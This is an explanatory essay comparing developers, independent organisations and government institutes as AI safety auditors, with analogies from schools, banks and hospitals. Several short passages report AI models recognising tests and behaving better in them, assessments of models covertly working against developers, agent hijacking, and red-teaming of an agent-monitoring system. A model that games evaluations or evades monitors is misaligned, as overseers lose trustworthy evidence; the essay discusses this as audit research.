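# Who should run AI safety audits: developers, independent auditors or government bodies

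## What an AI safety audit is and who can run one

An AI safety audit checks an AI model, or the company that builds it, against a stated standard. The model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The standard may concern what the model can do (such as write working attack software), how it behaves on long tasks without supervision, or how the company protects its systems and decides what to release. Developers run these audits on their own models, and independent organisations and government institutes run them too.

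Who should run AI safety audits became a public question in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge leaves open how much an outside auditor's verdict is worth compared with the developer's or a government's when all three apply the same standard.

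People in the field often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines an evaluation as any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. A hacking test is therefore an evaluation, and its score becomes audit evidence once someone compares it with a stated threshold and reports whether the model is above or below it.

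Assurance is the confidence a reader can justifiably have in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of it. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the two highest not yet feasible.

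The word "standard" also overstates how settled AI testing is. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a testing framework that would leave the specific methods open. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that no standards yet exist for evaluations by outsiders working inside a developer (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Two auditors can therefore apply the same written requirement to a model but run quite different tests.

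### The three stages of an audit

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divided every audit into three stages: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that different bodies can carry out different stages. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues used these cases to develop a rule for assigning AI audits, but they did not measure whose audits worked better.

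A test for dangerous cyber capability shows what each stage involves. Suppose a standard forbids releasing any model that can break into a defended company network without human help.

To prepare the test, someone has to build a simulated network, choose its defences, decide which tools and how much computing power the model gets, and set a threshold, such as success in more than one attempt out of ten.

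To collect the evidence for an audit, someone runs the model and keeps the logs. This takes skill, because a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as safeguards that made it refuse or a bad connection between the model and its tools set up by the testers.

Honest experts could disagree when judging the evidence from an audit. Suppose the model breaks in once in ten attempts and stops one step short in three others. It has stayed below the threshold, but two experts could read the same logs and reach different conclusions about whether it lacks the capability.

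A government institute that knows how real attackers work could build the test network, a commercial firm could run the model on it, and the developer could judge the logs. A failure at any stage is enough to let a dangerous model through. Judging the logs strictly cannot make up for a test that was too easy, and even a hard test is wasted if nobody seriously tried to make the model succeed.

Scale AI's February 2025 announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, describes how Scale, a commercial firm, and the US government's AI Safety Institute would divide the work of testing. They would write the tests together and Scale would run them. Each developer would choose whether to share its results with the government.

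In other cases the outsider carries out only the last stage, reviewing evidence that the developer has gathered. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research. Anthropic had gathered the evidence, including an internal survey on the use of its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things. A reviewer in this position can judge the evidence to be thin, as METR did, but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody at the company looked for.

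Buck, of the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks the case is weak for having one body both collect the facts and judge them. He separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis", argues that they call for different skills, and criticises Brundage and colleagues for conflating them. He also expects that outsiders will need to produce only a small part of the relevant facts. If he is right, any errors developers make in collecting facts will carry over into most outside verdicts.

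A government test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, supports the opposite conclusion. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was testing the product's defences, not a model's ability to attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team came to doubt that reading and was able to collect more evidence. It combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first findings and passed them to a separate judge, the judge would probably have called them harmless.

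### The three kinds of auditing body

**Developers.** Large developers use their own staff to test models and often publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. NPR found that these reports can give little detail on how the company reached its results. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice. Outside assessors may confirm that work, repeat it with their own methods, or supplement it.

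Developers know their systems best. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones, but warned that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues warn that release schedules can lead a company to press its safety team to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Developers can also test each other's systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. This avoided self-assessment, but each company was evaluating a competitor that was also evaluating it.

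**Independent auditors.** This group takes in both non-profits and commercial firms. Besides METR, it includes Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with these organisations and with Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. They are to act as embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of labour:

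- Apollo Research assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

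By the definition above, Goodfire's task is closer to consultancy than to an audit. The commercial market also mixes the two. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes firms that attack a system to find where it breaks, firms that supply doctors or insurance adjusters to judge its answers, and firms that sell testing software. Large consultancies have also entered the market, and Anthropic chose Accenture for its first embedded evaluation.

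**Government bodies.** The United States set up its AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later replaced the institute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work, and OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. UK AISI claims only that an independent evaluation can give a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The EU AI Office is different because it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Nine countries and the European Union also work together on how to measure advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published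 the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Government and independent auditors sometimes work together. METR, a non-profit, is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office, so a public body's view of a model may be based partly on METR's work.

### What "independent" can mean

An auditor can be independent of a developer in three ways: the developer does not pay it, does not select it, or does not control publication. Independence in one of these ways does not guarantee independence in the others.

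METR, a well-documented case, is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments. It does receive free access to models, and NPR reported its disclosure that this access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff for an assessment that METR published in November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic's redactions then limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, insisted that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. In the same post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote, "We redacted a lot". These statements can both be true, because METR could reach its own conclusions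 even though Anthropic restricted what it could show. But readers have less assurance when they cannot see the evidence, even if the conclusion is right.

So METR was independent of the developer in payment, at least in cash, but not in selection and only partly in publication. Even a non-profit would lack all three kinds of independence if it accepted a fee on otherwise similar terms and gave the developer a veto over its report.

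A developer can control which individuals work on an audit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which OpenAI employees they may speak to. A developer can also have partial control over what is published. Under Apollo Research's terms, which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from a report but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

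Governments test AI models as well as companies do, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". CAISI, for example, has evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose files anyone can download, and Buck classes that work as involving no company secrets. For unreleased models, however, CAISI and AISI depend on voluntary agreements, so companies keep some control over who audits them even though public money funds the work. Brundage and colleagues also list political pressure, alongside commercial influence, as a risk for any auditor.

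In ordinary assurance work, a company may choose its own auditor. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for such engagements, a regulator, a third party or the organisation being examined may commission the work. Other safeguards are needed when the company makes the choice. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier developers neither own nor govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business because, according to NPR, it also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools by companies.

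These conditions apply to organisations, but individual assessors can also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to assessors who hold shares in a developer or later take a job there. The Forum's own standard, AEF-1, has a checklist for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist's employment question covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but misses those who have just left or are considering a job offer.

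### What comparable assurance would mean

An auditor's independence matters because it may affect the verdict. Two auditing bodies give comparable assurance on a standard if they have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate, and if both deliver their verdicts in time to matter. The miss rate is the share of noncompliant systems that a body reports as passing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant systems that it reports as failing. Stein and colleagues make a similar distinction between an audit's quality, meaning its accuracy, and its cost and delay.

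How much a pass is worth depends on these rates and on how common failing systems are. Let *f* be the share of systems that fail the standard, *m* the miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Passes come from two sources: failing systems that the body missed, *f* × *m*, and sound systems that it rightly cleared, (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*). Hence

chance that a passed system fails = *f* × *m* / (*f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*))

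This example uses invented numbers: 1,000 systems, of which 20% fail the standard, and two auditing bodies, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Strict body (miss rate 10%) | Lax body (miss rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing systems that pass | 20 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Sound systems that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| All passes | 780 | 860 |
| Chance that a passed system fails | 2.6% | 11.6% |

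A system passed by the lax body is more than four times as likely to fail the standard as one passed by the strict body. An observer would have trouble telling the bodies apart by their pass rates, because the lax body passes 86% of systems and the strict body 78%, a difference of about one verdict among a dozen models. The risk that remains after a pass depends on how many systems fail the standard, as well as on the auditor's quality. If only 5% failed, a system passed by the lax body would have a 2.7% chance of failing the standard, about the same as the strict body achieves in the table.

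False alarms have less effect on how reliable a pass is. Raising the strict body's false-alarm rate from 5% to 25% increases the chance that a passed system fails only from 2.6% to 3.2%. But it also increases the number of sound systems held back from 40 to 200, so developers who can choose their auditor have a good reason to avoid that one.

Bad timing can cancel the benefits of an audit. However careful the auditor, a system released before the auditor reaches a verdict still has the 20% chance of failure it started with. Brundage and colleagues also warn that developers change their systems so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

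These rates are rarely available for any body that audits AI. Calculating a miss rate requires a set of systems known to fail the standard, and nobody has the true answers to check audit results against. An inspector who doubts a factory's pollution reading can measure again at the same chimney, but an AI audit often has to judge what a model would do in circumstances that no tester has created. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of a test. Some models also recognise tests and may behave better in them, so a clean result may not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

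Later events rarely show whether an audit was right. If a model passes and no disaster follows, it may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. If an audit finds a fault, the developer may repair it before release, and then nobody learns what the unrepaired model would have done. Brundage and colleagues report such repairs of faults that AISI and CAISI found. There are also few frontier models by which to judge an auditor. With 20 models and the example's 20% failure rate, four would fail, and even the strict body would miss at least one of them about a third of the time.

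Outside testers can show that a developer's checks miss some problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's own checks had evidently missed these. How much those checks miss in general is still unknown, as is what the two testers missed. Even when two bodies test the same model and agree, both may have missed the same problem.

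## Identical rules under different bodies: schools, banks and hospitals

To compare a developer, a non-profit and a government institute as auditors, a researcher would keep the standard the same and change only who applies it. Nobody appears to have done this for AI on a useful scale, but three cases from other fields are close to such a test. In Kenya, a ministry and a charity hired teachers on the same contract. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks, and state inspectors revisit hospitals that a private non-profit has just inspected. In all three cases, the results depended on which body was responsible, though some of the reasons have no obvious counterpart in AI.

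### Kenya: the same contract from two employers

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts outside the civil service. A contract teacher costs far less than a civil servant and, in theory, keeps the job only by doing it well. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the scheme in 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They sorted similar schools into groups of three and drew lots to decide what each school would get. Sixty-four schools got no extra teacher, 64 got one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The contracts, timetable and instructions were identical under both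 providers. The same team tested pupils in all the schools, and separate examiners marked the written papers blind.

The programme ran for 17 months. Under World Vision, test scores were about 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools with no extra teacher, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 57th percentile. Under the ministry, the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

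The gap between the two depends on adjusting for the schools' starting scores. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 under World Vision and 0.12 under the ministry, too close to tell apart. But pupils in the ministry's schools had scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher before the trial began. Bold and colleagues checked for tampering with the draw and faults in the early tests, found nothing that worried them, and treated the imbalance as chance. Even with the adjustment, the difference is significant only at the 10% level in one version of the analysis, and at the 5% level in another that compares each school with its own earlier results.

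Hiring explains little of the gap. The ministry filled the post at some point in 88% of its schools and World Vision in 86%, and both put the teachers in the right grades. World Vision kept its posts filled for longer, 13.0 months on average against 11.6. But when Bold and colleagues counted only the months in which a school had its contract teacher, the ministry's effect was still close to zero.

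To find out what else had differed, they drew on school visits and on interviews with 111 of the contract teachers.

| | Ministry | World Vision | Link with gains in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in salary | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | Lower gains with longer delays (weak evidence) |
| School had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% | Higher gains, but could be chance |
| Teacher present when checked | 63% | 73% | Higher gains, but could be chance |
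| Teacher turnover | 71% | 45% | Lower gains, but could be chance |
| Teacher a friend or relative of school staff or committee | 67% | 37% | None detectable |
| Teacher felt the union represented them | 38% | 15% | Lower gains (weak evidence) |

Late pay is the best-supported administrative cause. If it did hold back teaching, the extra month's delay would account for about a third of the gap between the two employers. Late pay may also be a symptom of a district office that did other things badly. The ministry's schools had fewer monitoring visits, but the evidence that visits raised scores is too imprecise to rely on. The difference in teacher attendance could be due to chance.

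The more interesting explanation involves the national teachers' union. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The union wanted permanent jobs and union wages for them. It sued, organised a national strike, and in September 2011 won permanent civil service posts for all 18,000. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but Bold and colleagues suspect that those working for the ministry expected something similar and so stopped believing that their jobs depended on performance. If so, the two groups understood the same fixed-term contract differently.

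Several findings fit this account. Teachers in the two groups were equally likely to take part in union action, but far more of the ministry's teachers felt that the union represented them. Contact with the union, or with one of the 18,000, was associated with test gains 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations lower in the ministry's schools, but not in World Vision's. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half the gap.

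That estimate is much less secure than the main result. The draw decided who employed each teacher, but not which teachers met a union official or were paid late, and schools where these things happened may have differed in other ways. Bold and colleagues also point out that the drop in scores associated with feeling represented by the union is almost exactly as large as the gap between the two employers. But the share of teachers who felt represented was only 23 percentage points higher under the ministry. Multiplying the drop by that difference gives about 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of the gap.

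The trial also varied the contract. Some schools offered about $121 a month and others $67. In some, the school's management committee hired and paid the teacher, while in others head office did. Half the committees also received training in how to supervise the teacher. Both employers did best with high pay and a trained committee. Under those conditions, World Vision's gain was 0.81 standard deviations where the school hired and 0.16 where head office did, while the ministry's was 0.11 where the school hired and 0.53 where head office did. These results are a reason to doubt that one design suits every organisation, but each figure comes from just four schools, too few to show which design suits which organisation.

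Bold and colleagues warn against ranking charities above governments on the strength of their trial, and note that Kenya's government successfully ran a national deworming campaign based on earlier research. The trial also can't show whose AI audits would be more accurate, because it concerned teaching, which is a service, rather than a judgement like an audit.

Developers might respond differently to the same audit standard depending on who enforces it. Suppose a standard bars the release of any model that fails. A developer has less reason to prepare carefully if it expects the government to give in to lobbying, or knows that a non-profit auditor cannot stop a release. The models would then differ in safety before either auditor had run a test, even though the standard was identical.

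Scale also matters. World Vision was looking after 64 schools, while the ministry was also hiring 18,000 teachers and fighting a union. METR and Apollo Research are in a roughly similar position to World Vision because they review a few companies that have agreed to it. A government that imposed the same review on every developer could expect organised opposition that voluntary reviews do not provoke. A successful pilot by a non-profit is therefore weak evidence of how a compulsory government version would perform. The results on hiring also suggest that a procedure built around one body's strengths may put another at a disadvantage, so holding every detail fixed can tilt a comparison towards the body the procedure was designed for.

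### US banks: two supervisors taking turns

Bank supervision is closer to auditing, because an examiner inspects a bank and gives it a rating. Comparing supervisors is normally difficult because a US bank can choose a national or a state charter, and the charter determines its supervisor. If one supervisor's banks have better ratings, the supervisor may be lenient, or sound banks may prefer it.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using the Riegle Act of 1994. The law has state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal supervisors at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, to spare them two examinations in the same year. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to its system and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. State-chartered banks made up about 80% of US commercial banks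 over the period studied and held 38% of the assets.

The rotation addresses selection bias because federal and state supervisors take turns examining each bank on a set schedule. A bank whose loans are going bad is no more likely to be due for a federal examination than for a state one, so across many banks and years, the two supervisors see banks in the same average condition. Each bank also serves as its own comparison, so lasting differences between banks, such as size or region, cannot produce the result.

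Banks can still tidy up their books before the tougher federal examiners arrive, and Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that they do. This would make banks look healthier to those examiners and narrow the measured difference, so the true difference is probably larger.

Each examination ends in a rating known as CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The difference appeared in all six components and was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital.

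Federal examiners' greater toughness might reflect a lower miss rate than the states', a higher false-alarm rate, or both, so it doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate.

Judging by later bank failures, state supervisors probably missed real problems at some of the banks they rated better than federal supervisors did. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and more of their banks were unable to repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. The FDIC also had to sell the assets of failed banks there at a bigger discount. For individual banks, a wider gap between the state and federal ratings predicted later failure, which it should not have done if the federal downgrades were all false alarms.

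It is harder to show that leniency caused the failures. The rotation determines which supervisor visits a bank this year, but not which states have lenient supervisors. A local recession could cause bank failures and also make the state's supervisor more lenient, and Agarwal and colleagues did find that state supervisors became more lenient when the local economy was weak. The false-alarm rate is also unknown. A bank that survived a federal downgrade may have been healthy all along, or may have survived because the downgrade forced it to raise capital. The same problem arises when a developer repairs an AI model after a bad audit.

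Agarwal and colleagues considered whether state and federal supervisors might be dividing the work sensibly, with a light check followed by a thorough one. They rejected this explanation for two reasons. State supervisors kept raising ratings that federal supervisors had lowered, which they would not do if their own check were meant to be the lighter one. The states were also most lenient in hard times, when a thorough check would be most useful.

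Concern for the local economy was one of the main reasons for the states' leniency, and local unemployment had the largest effect of all the factors tested. A shortage of money and skilled staff also contributed. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

Because both supervisors are public bodies, the study can't show how governments compare with developers or independent auditors. It is evidence, however, that government audits vary in how much assurance they provide. Even two federal agencies can differ in how they supervise. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC oversaw Washington Mutual inconsistently, and a congressional investigation largely blamed their delayed action for the bank's failure, the biggest in US history.

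The causes of leniency could easily recur in AI. An institute whose government hopes to attract AI companies is in a similar position to a state supervisor worried about local jobs, and government testers compete with developers for the same specialists. Two bodies are also likely to differ most on the parts of a standard that depend on judgement. Two auditors can check a result such as success in six attempts out of ten, but deciding whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" is much like an examiner assessing a bank's management.

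AI auditors could easily take turns in the same way, but it would take a long time to show whether one was more lenient than another. Suppose one auditor would fail 20% of models and another 10%. By the usual statistical formula, each would have to audit about 200 models before a study had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both audited every model, and the lenient auditor never failed one that the strict auditor passed, about 80 models would be enough, but that is still far more than the frontier developers release in a year. Rotation would also be a less even comparison for AI auditors, because successive models differ much more than a bank does from one examination to the next.

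AI audits may do better to copy the arrangement for banks before the Riegle Act, when both federal and state supervisors oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found supervision significantly more lenient when the examiners alternated than when the tougher one took part every time. A developer audited alternately by a strict body and a lax one could likewise get the easier examination for every second model.

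### US hospitals: inspecting again after the inspector

The hospital case is the closest of the three to the choice of who should audit AI, because it compares a private non-profit with government inspectors. Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation", which cover areas such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. Most hospitals show they comply by passing an inspection every three years by the Joint Commission, a non-profit accreditor.

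The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, checks the work of the accreditor, the Joint Commission, by having state agencies reinspect a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days. *Medicare* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed these validation surveys from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found a serious deficiency in 157 of the 500 accredited hospitals they visited. The Joint Commission had found no comparable problem in 123 of those 157 hospitals (78%).

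Some of the missed problems were dangerous. GAO describes a Texas hospital where staff gave drugs without a doctor's orders and gave an emergency patient a double dose of narcotics with no explanation. The patient later died. State inspectors also made a finding about this hospital. Slightly more than half of the missed deficiencies concerned the physical environment, mainly fire safety, and the rest concerned patient care. The Joint Commission missed 81% of the physical environment deficiencies and about 60% of those in patient care.

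The Joint Commission objected that the figures were misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. This is consistent with GAO's figures, in which state inspectors checked about 11,000 conditions across the 500 hospitals and found 241 serious deficiencies, or roughly 2%. But nearly a third of the hospitals had at least one serious deficiency. A developer could likewise report that a model passed 98% of its safety tests even if it failed the most important one.

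A fault that the state finds may also be new, because a hospital can deteriorate in 60 days. For every disputed case, CMS staff considered whether the problem was likely to have existed when the Joint Commission visited, and they let the Joint Commission argue its side. This makes the 78% more credible, but it also means the figure depends partly on CMS's judgement. The Joint Commission also blamed differences in how state inspectors interpreted the conditions.

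Some of the fire-safety problems that the Joint Commission "missed" may have been ones the hospitals already knew about. Since 1995 it had let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire code and plan their own corrections. If a hospital was following its approved plan, the Joint Commission's inspectors did not record the remaining faults. In *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*, a Joint Commission representative accepted that it needed to assess fire safety better, but disputed that every difference in the GAO report put patients at risk.

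When outside auditors review evidence collected by an AI developer, as METR did, they depend on self-assessment in the same way. CMS did not object to self-assessment, but it recommended that hospitals use qualified assessors, such as fire marshals, and hand over the results before the inspectors arrived.

#### How good were the state inspectors?

The 78% figure is based on the assumption that the state inspectors were correct, but there is good reason to think they missed things too. In California, Illinois and Ohio, they found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of the hospitals they visited. In Florida and New York the figure was below 10%, and in Louisiana it was zero. All six states carried out at least 15 of these inspections. Hospitals may well differ between states, but probably not by that much. City and state officials have also disagreed about which companies complied with New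 York City's hiring-algorithm law.

A second inspection can help assess both inspectors if each one's findings are checked against the other's. If the Joint Commission and the state miss faults for unrelated reasons, the hospitals where the state found faults are a fair sample of all faulty hospitals, and the Joint Commission's 78% miss rate among them should hold for the rest. The hospitals that the Joint Commission failed could likewise be used to estimate the state's miss rate. GAO did not use the cases that only the Joint Commission had found, because a hospital might have fixed the fault before the state arrived, so there is no miss rate for the state.

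The assumption that the two bodies' misses were unrelated is also optimistic. If both overlooked the same faults, the Joint Commission's true miss rate was higher than 78%. AI auditors who share test suites and methods would be especially likely to miss the same faults.

#### The disparity rate

CMS summarises an accreditor's performance in a "disparity rate". This is the number of hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies, minus the number where the accreditor found comparable ones, divided by the number of hospitals sampled. For 2000 to 2002 it comes to (157 − 34) / 500, or about 25%. A rate of 20% or more would have triggered a formal review of any other accreditor.

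GAO criticised this measure because it mixes the quality of the inspector with the quality of the hospitals. In the notation introduced earlier for AI audits, where *f* is the share of systems that fail and *m* is the miss rate,

disparity rate = *f* × *m*

In the GAO sample, 31% of hospitals had serious deficiencies (*f*), and inspectors missed 78% of those hospitals (*m*). If hospitals improved until only 15% had serious deficiencies, the disparity rate would fall to 12% even if inspectors still missed 78% of them. GAO gives a more extreme example, in which an accreditor that missed all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 would have a disparity rate of 18% and be judged satisfactory. A regulator that used the same measure for AI auditors could approve an auditor that never found a problem, as long as most models were sound.

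More recent figures are higher. In comments on CMS's oversight of accreditors, NCHR, a US health research and advocacy group, cites CMS data showing disparity rates of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. The 46% covers hospital accreditors as a group, but the Joint Commission accredited 2,922 of about 3,500 accredited hospitals in 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

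The rise from 25% to 46% could mean that accreditors are missing more, that hospitals are worse or that state inspectors are stricter, and the disparity rate alone is not enough to tell which. If CMS still calculates the rate the same way, state inspectors must now be finding serious deficiencies in at least 46% of the hospitals they revisit, compared with 31% in the GAO sample. If the miss rate were still 78%, a disparity rate of 46% would mean that 59% of the hospitals had failed the state's inspection. CMS also suspended the repeat inspections during the pandemic, which leaves a gap in the series.

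The same CMS report shows that comparing auditors by their verdicts alone can mislead. In 2021 the Joint Commission reported denying accreditation to 4 hospitals in a year with 913 inspections. DNV, a competitor, denied 13 in a year with 167. DNV's much higher rate may reflect which hospitals it inspected rather than stricter judgment. Hospitals choose their accreditor, and no rotation evens out the two groups. A quarter of DNV's inspections were first inspections, against 4% of the Joint Commission's, and accreditors must deny any hospital that has a serious deficiency at its first inspection.

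CMS also found that accreditors sometimes recorded a problem accurately but rated it as less serious than their own notes justified, which can lead to too few denials. If an AI auditor published its logs as well as its verdict, others could at least find such errors.

Even a large and reliable difference between the Joint Commission and the states would not show that private ownership was the cause, because the two also face different incentives. Hospitals can choose their accreditor but not their state inspectors. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) examined a Joint Commission affiliate that offers consulting to hospitals. State inspectors have no comparable reason to protect that business. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed in the next section, better isolates the effect of such incentives.

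#### Watching the inspector instead

The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that CMS is phasing out the repeat inspections under a rule issued in June 2026. State inspectors will instead accompany the accreditor's team and assess its work on the spot. The change takes effect in June 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). One aim is to reduce the burden on hospitals, and AHA (2024) had asked for direct observation. CMS tried direct observation in 30 inspections in 2019.

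The advantage of observation is that both teams see the hospital on the same day, so changes between visits can't explain a disagreement. But the accreditor's inspectors will know that someone is watching. GAO had already found that nursing-home inspectors may work more attentively under observation, which hides how they normally perform. The state's team will also follow the accreditor's route through the building and may not look elsewhere.

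MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reports that the new rule defines separate disparity rates for "process" and "outcome". Watching inspectors at work is a reasonable way to assess their process, but assessing the outcome requires someone to establish independently what they should have found.

AI auditors could avoid part of this trade-off. A hospital changes from week to week, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, with its safeguards and settings, for a second auditor to test months later. The developer could not repair that copy between the two audits, and the first auditor would not need to know which of its verdicts the second would check. CMS once aimed to repeat 5% of the Joint Commission's inspections and later cut this to about 1%. Because there are so few frontier models, a government institute would have to repeat a much larger share of audits, perhaps all of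 them, to learn much about an auditor's miss rate. A stored copy would not help with audits of the company itself, such as its security or release decisions, because these change between visits as a hospital does.

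## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment shows how much private auditors' miss rate can change when the standard stays the same and only the terms of the job change. It can't show whether governments or developers would do better, because all the auditors were private.

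### How payment biases a report

A client that is free to hire a different auditor next year can influence a report without offering a bribe or asking for anything. The auditor can foresee that it may lose the client if its report is unfavorable, and that a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Strict auditors then lose business to lenient ones, so audits become more lenient on average even if no auditor changes its standards.

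Suppose an auditor has found a violation and is deciding whether to report it. Let *q* be the chance that a bad report drives the client away, *V* the value of that client's future business, *p* the chance that someone detects a false pass, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cared only about money would pass the client whenever

*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

As a hypothetical example, if a client's future business is worth $1 million and half of all clients leave after a bad report, giving a bad report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a detected false pass would cost the auditor $5 million, a false pass is more profitable than an honest bad report when the chance of detection is below 10%.

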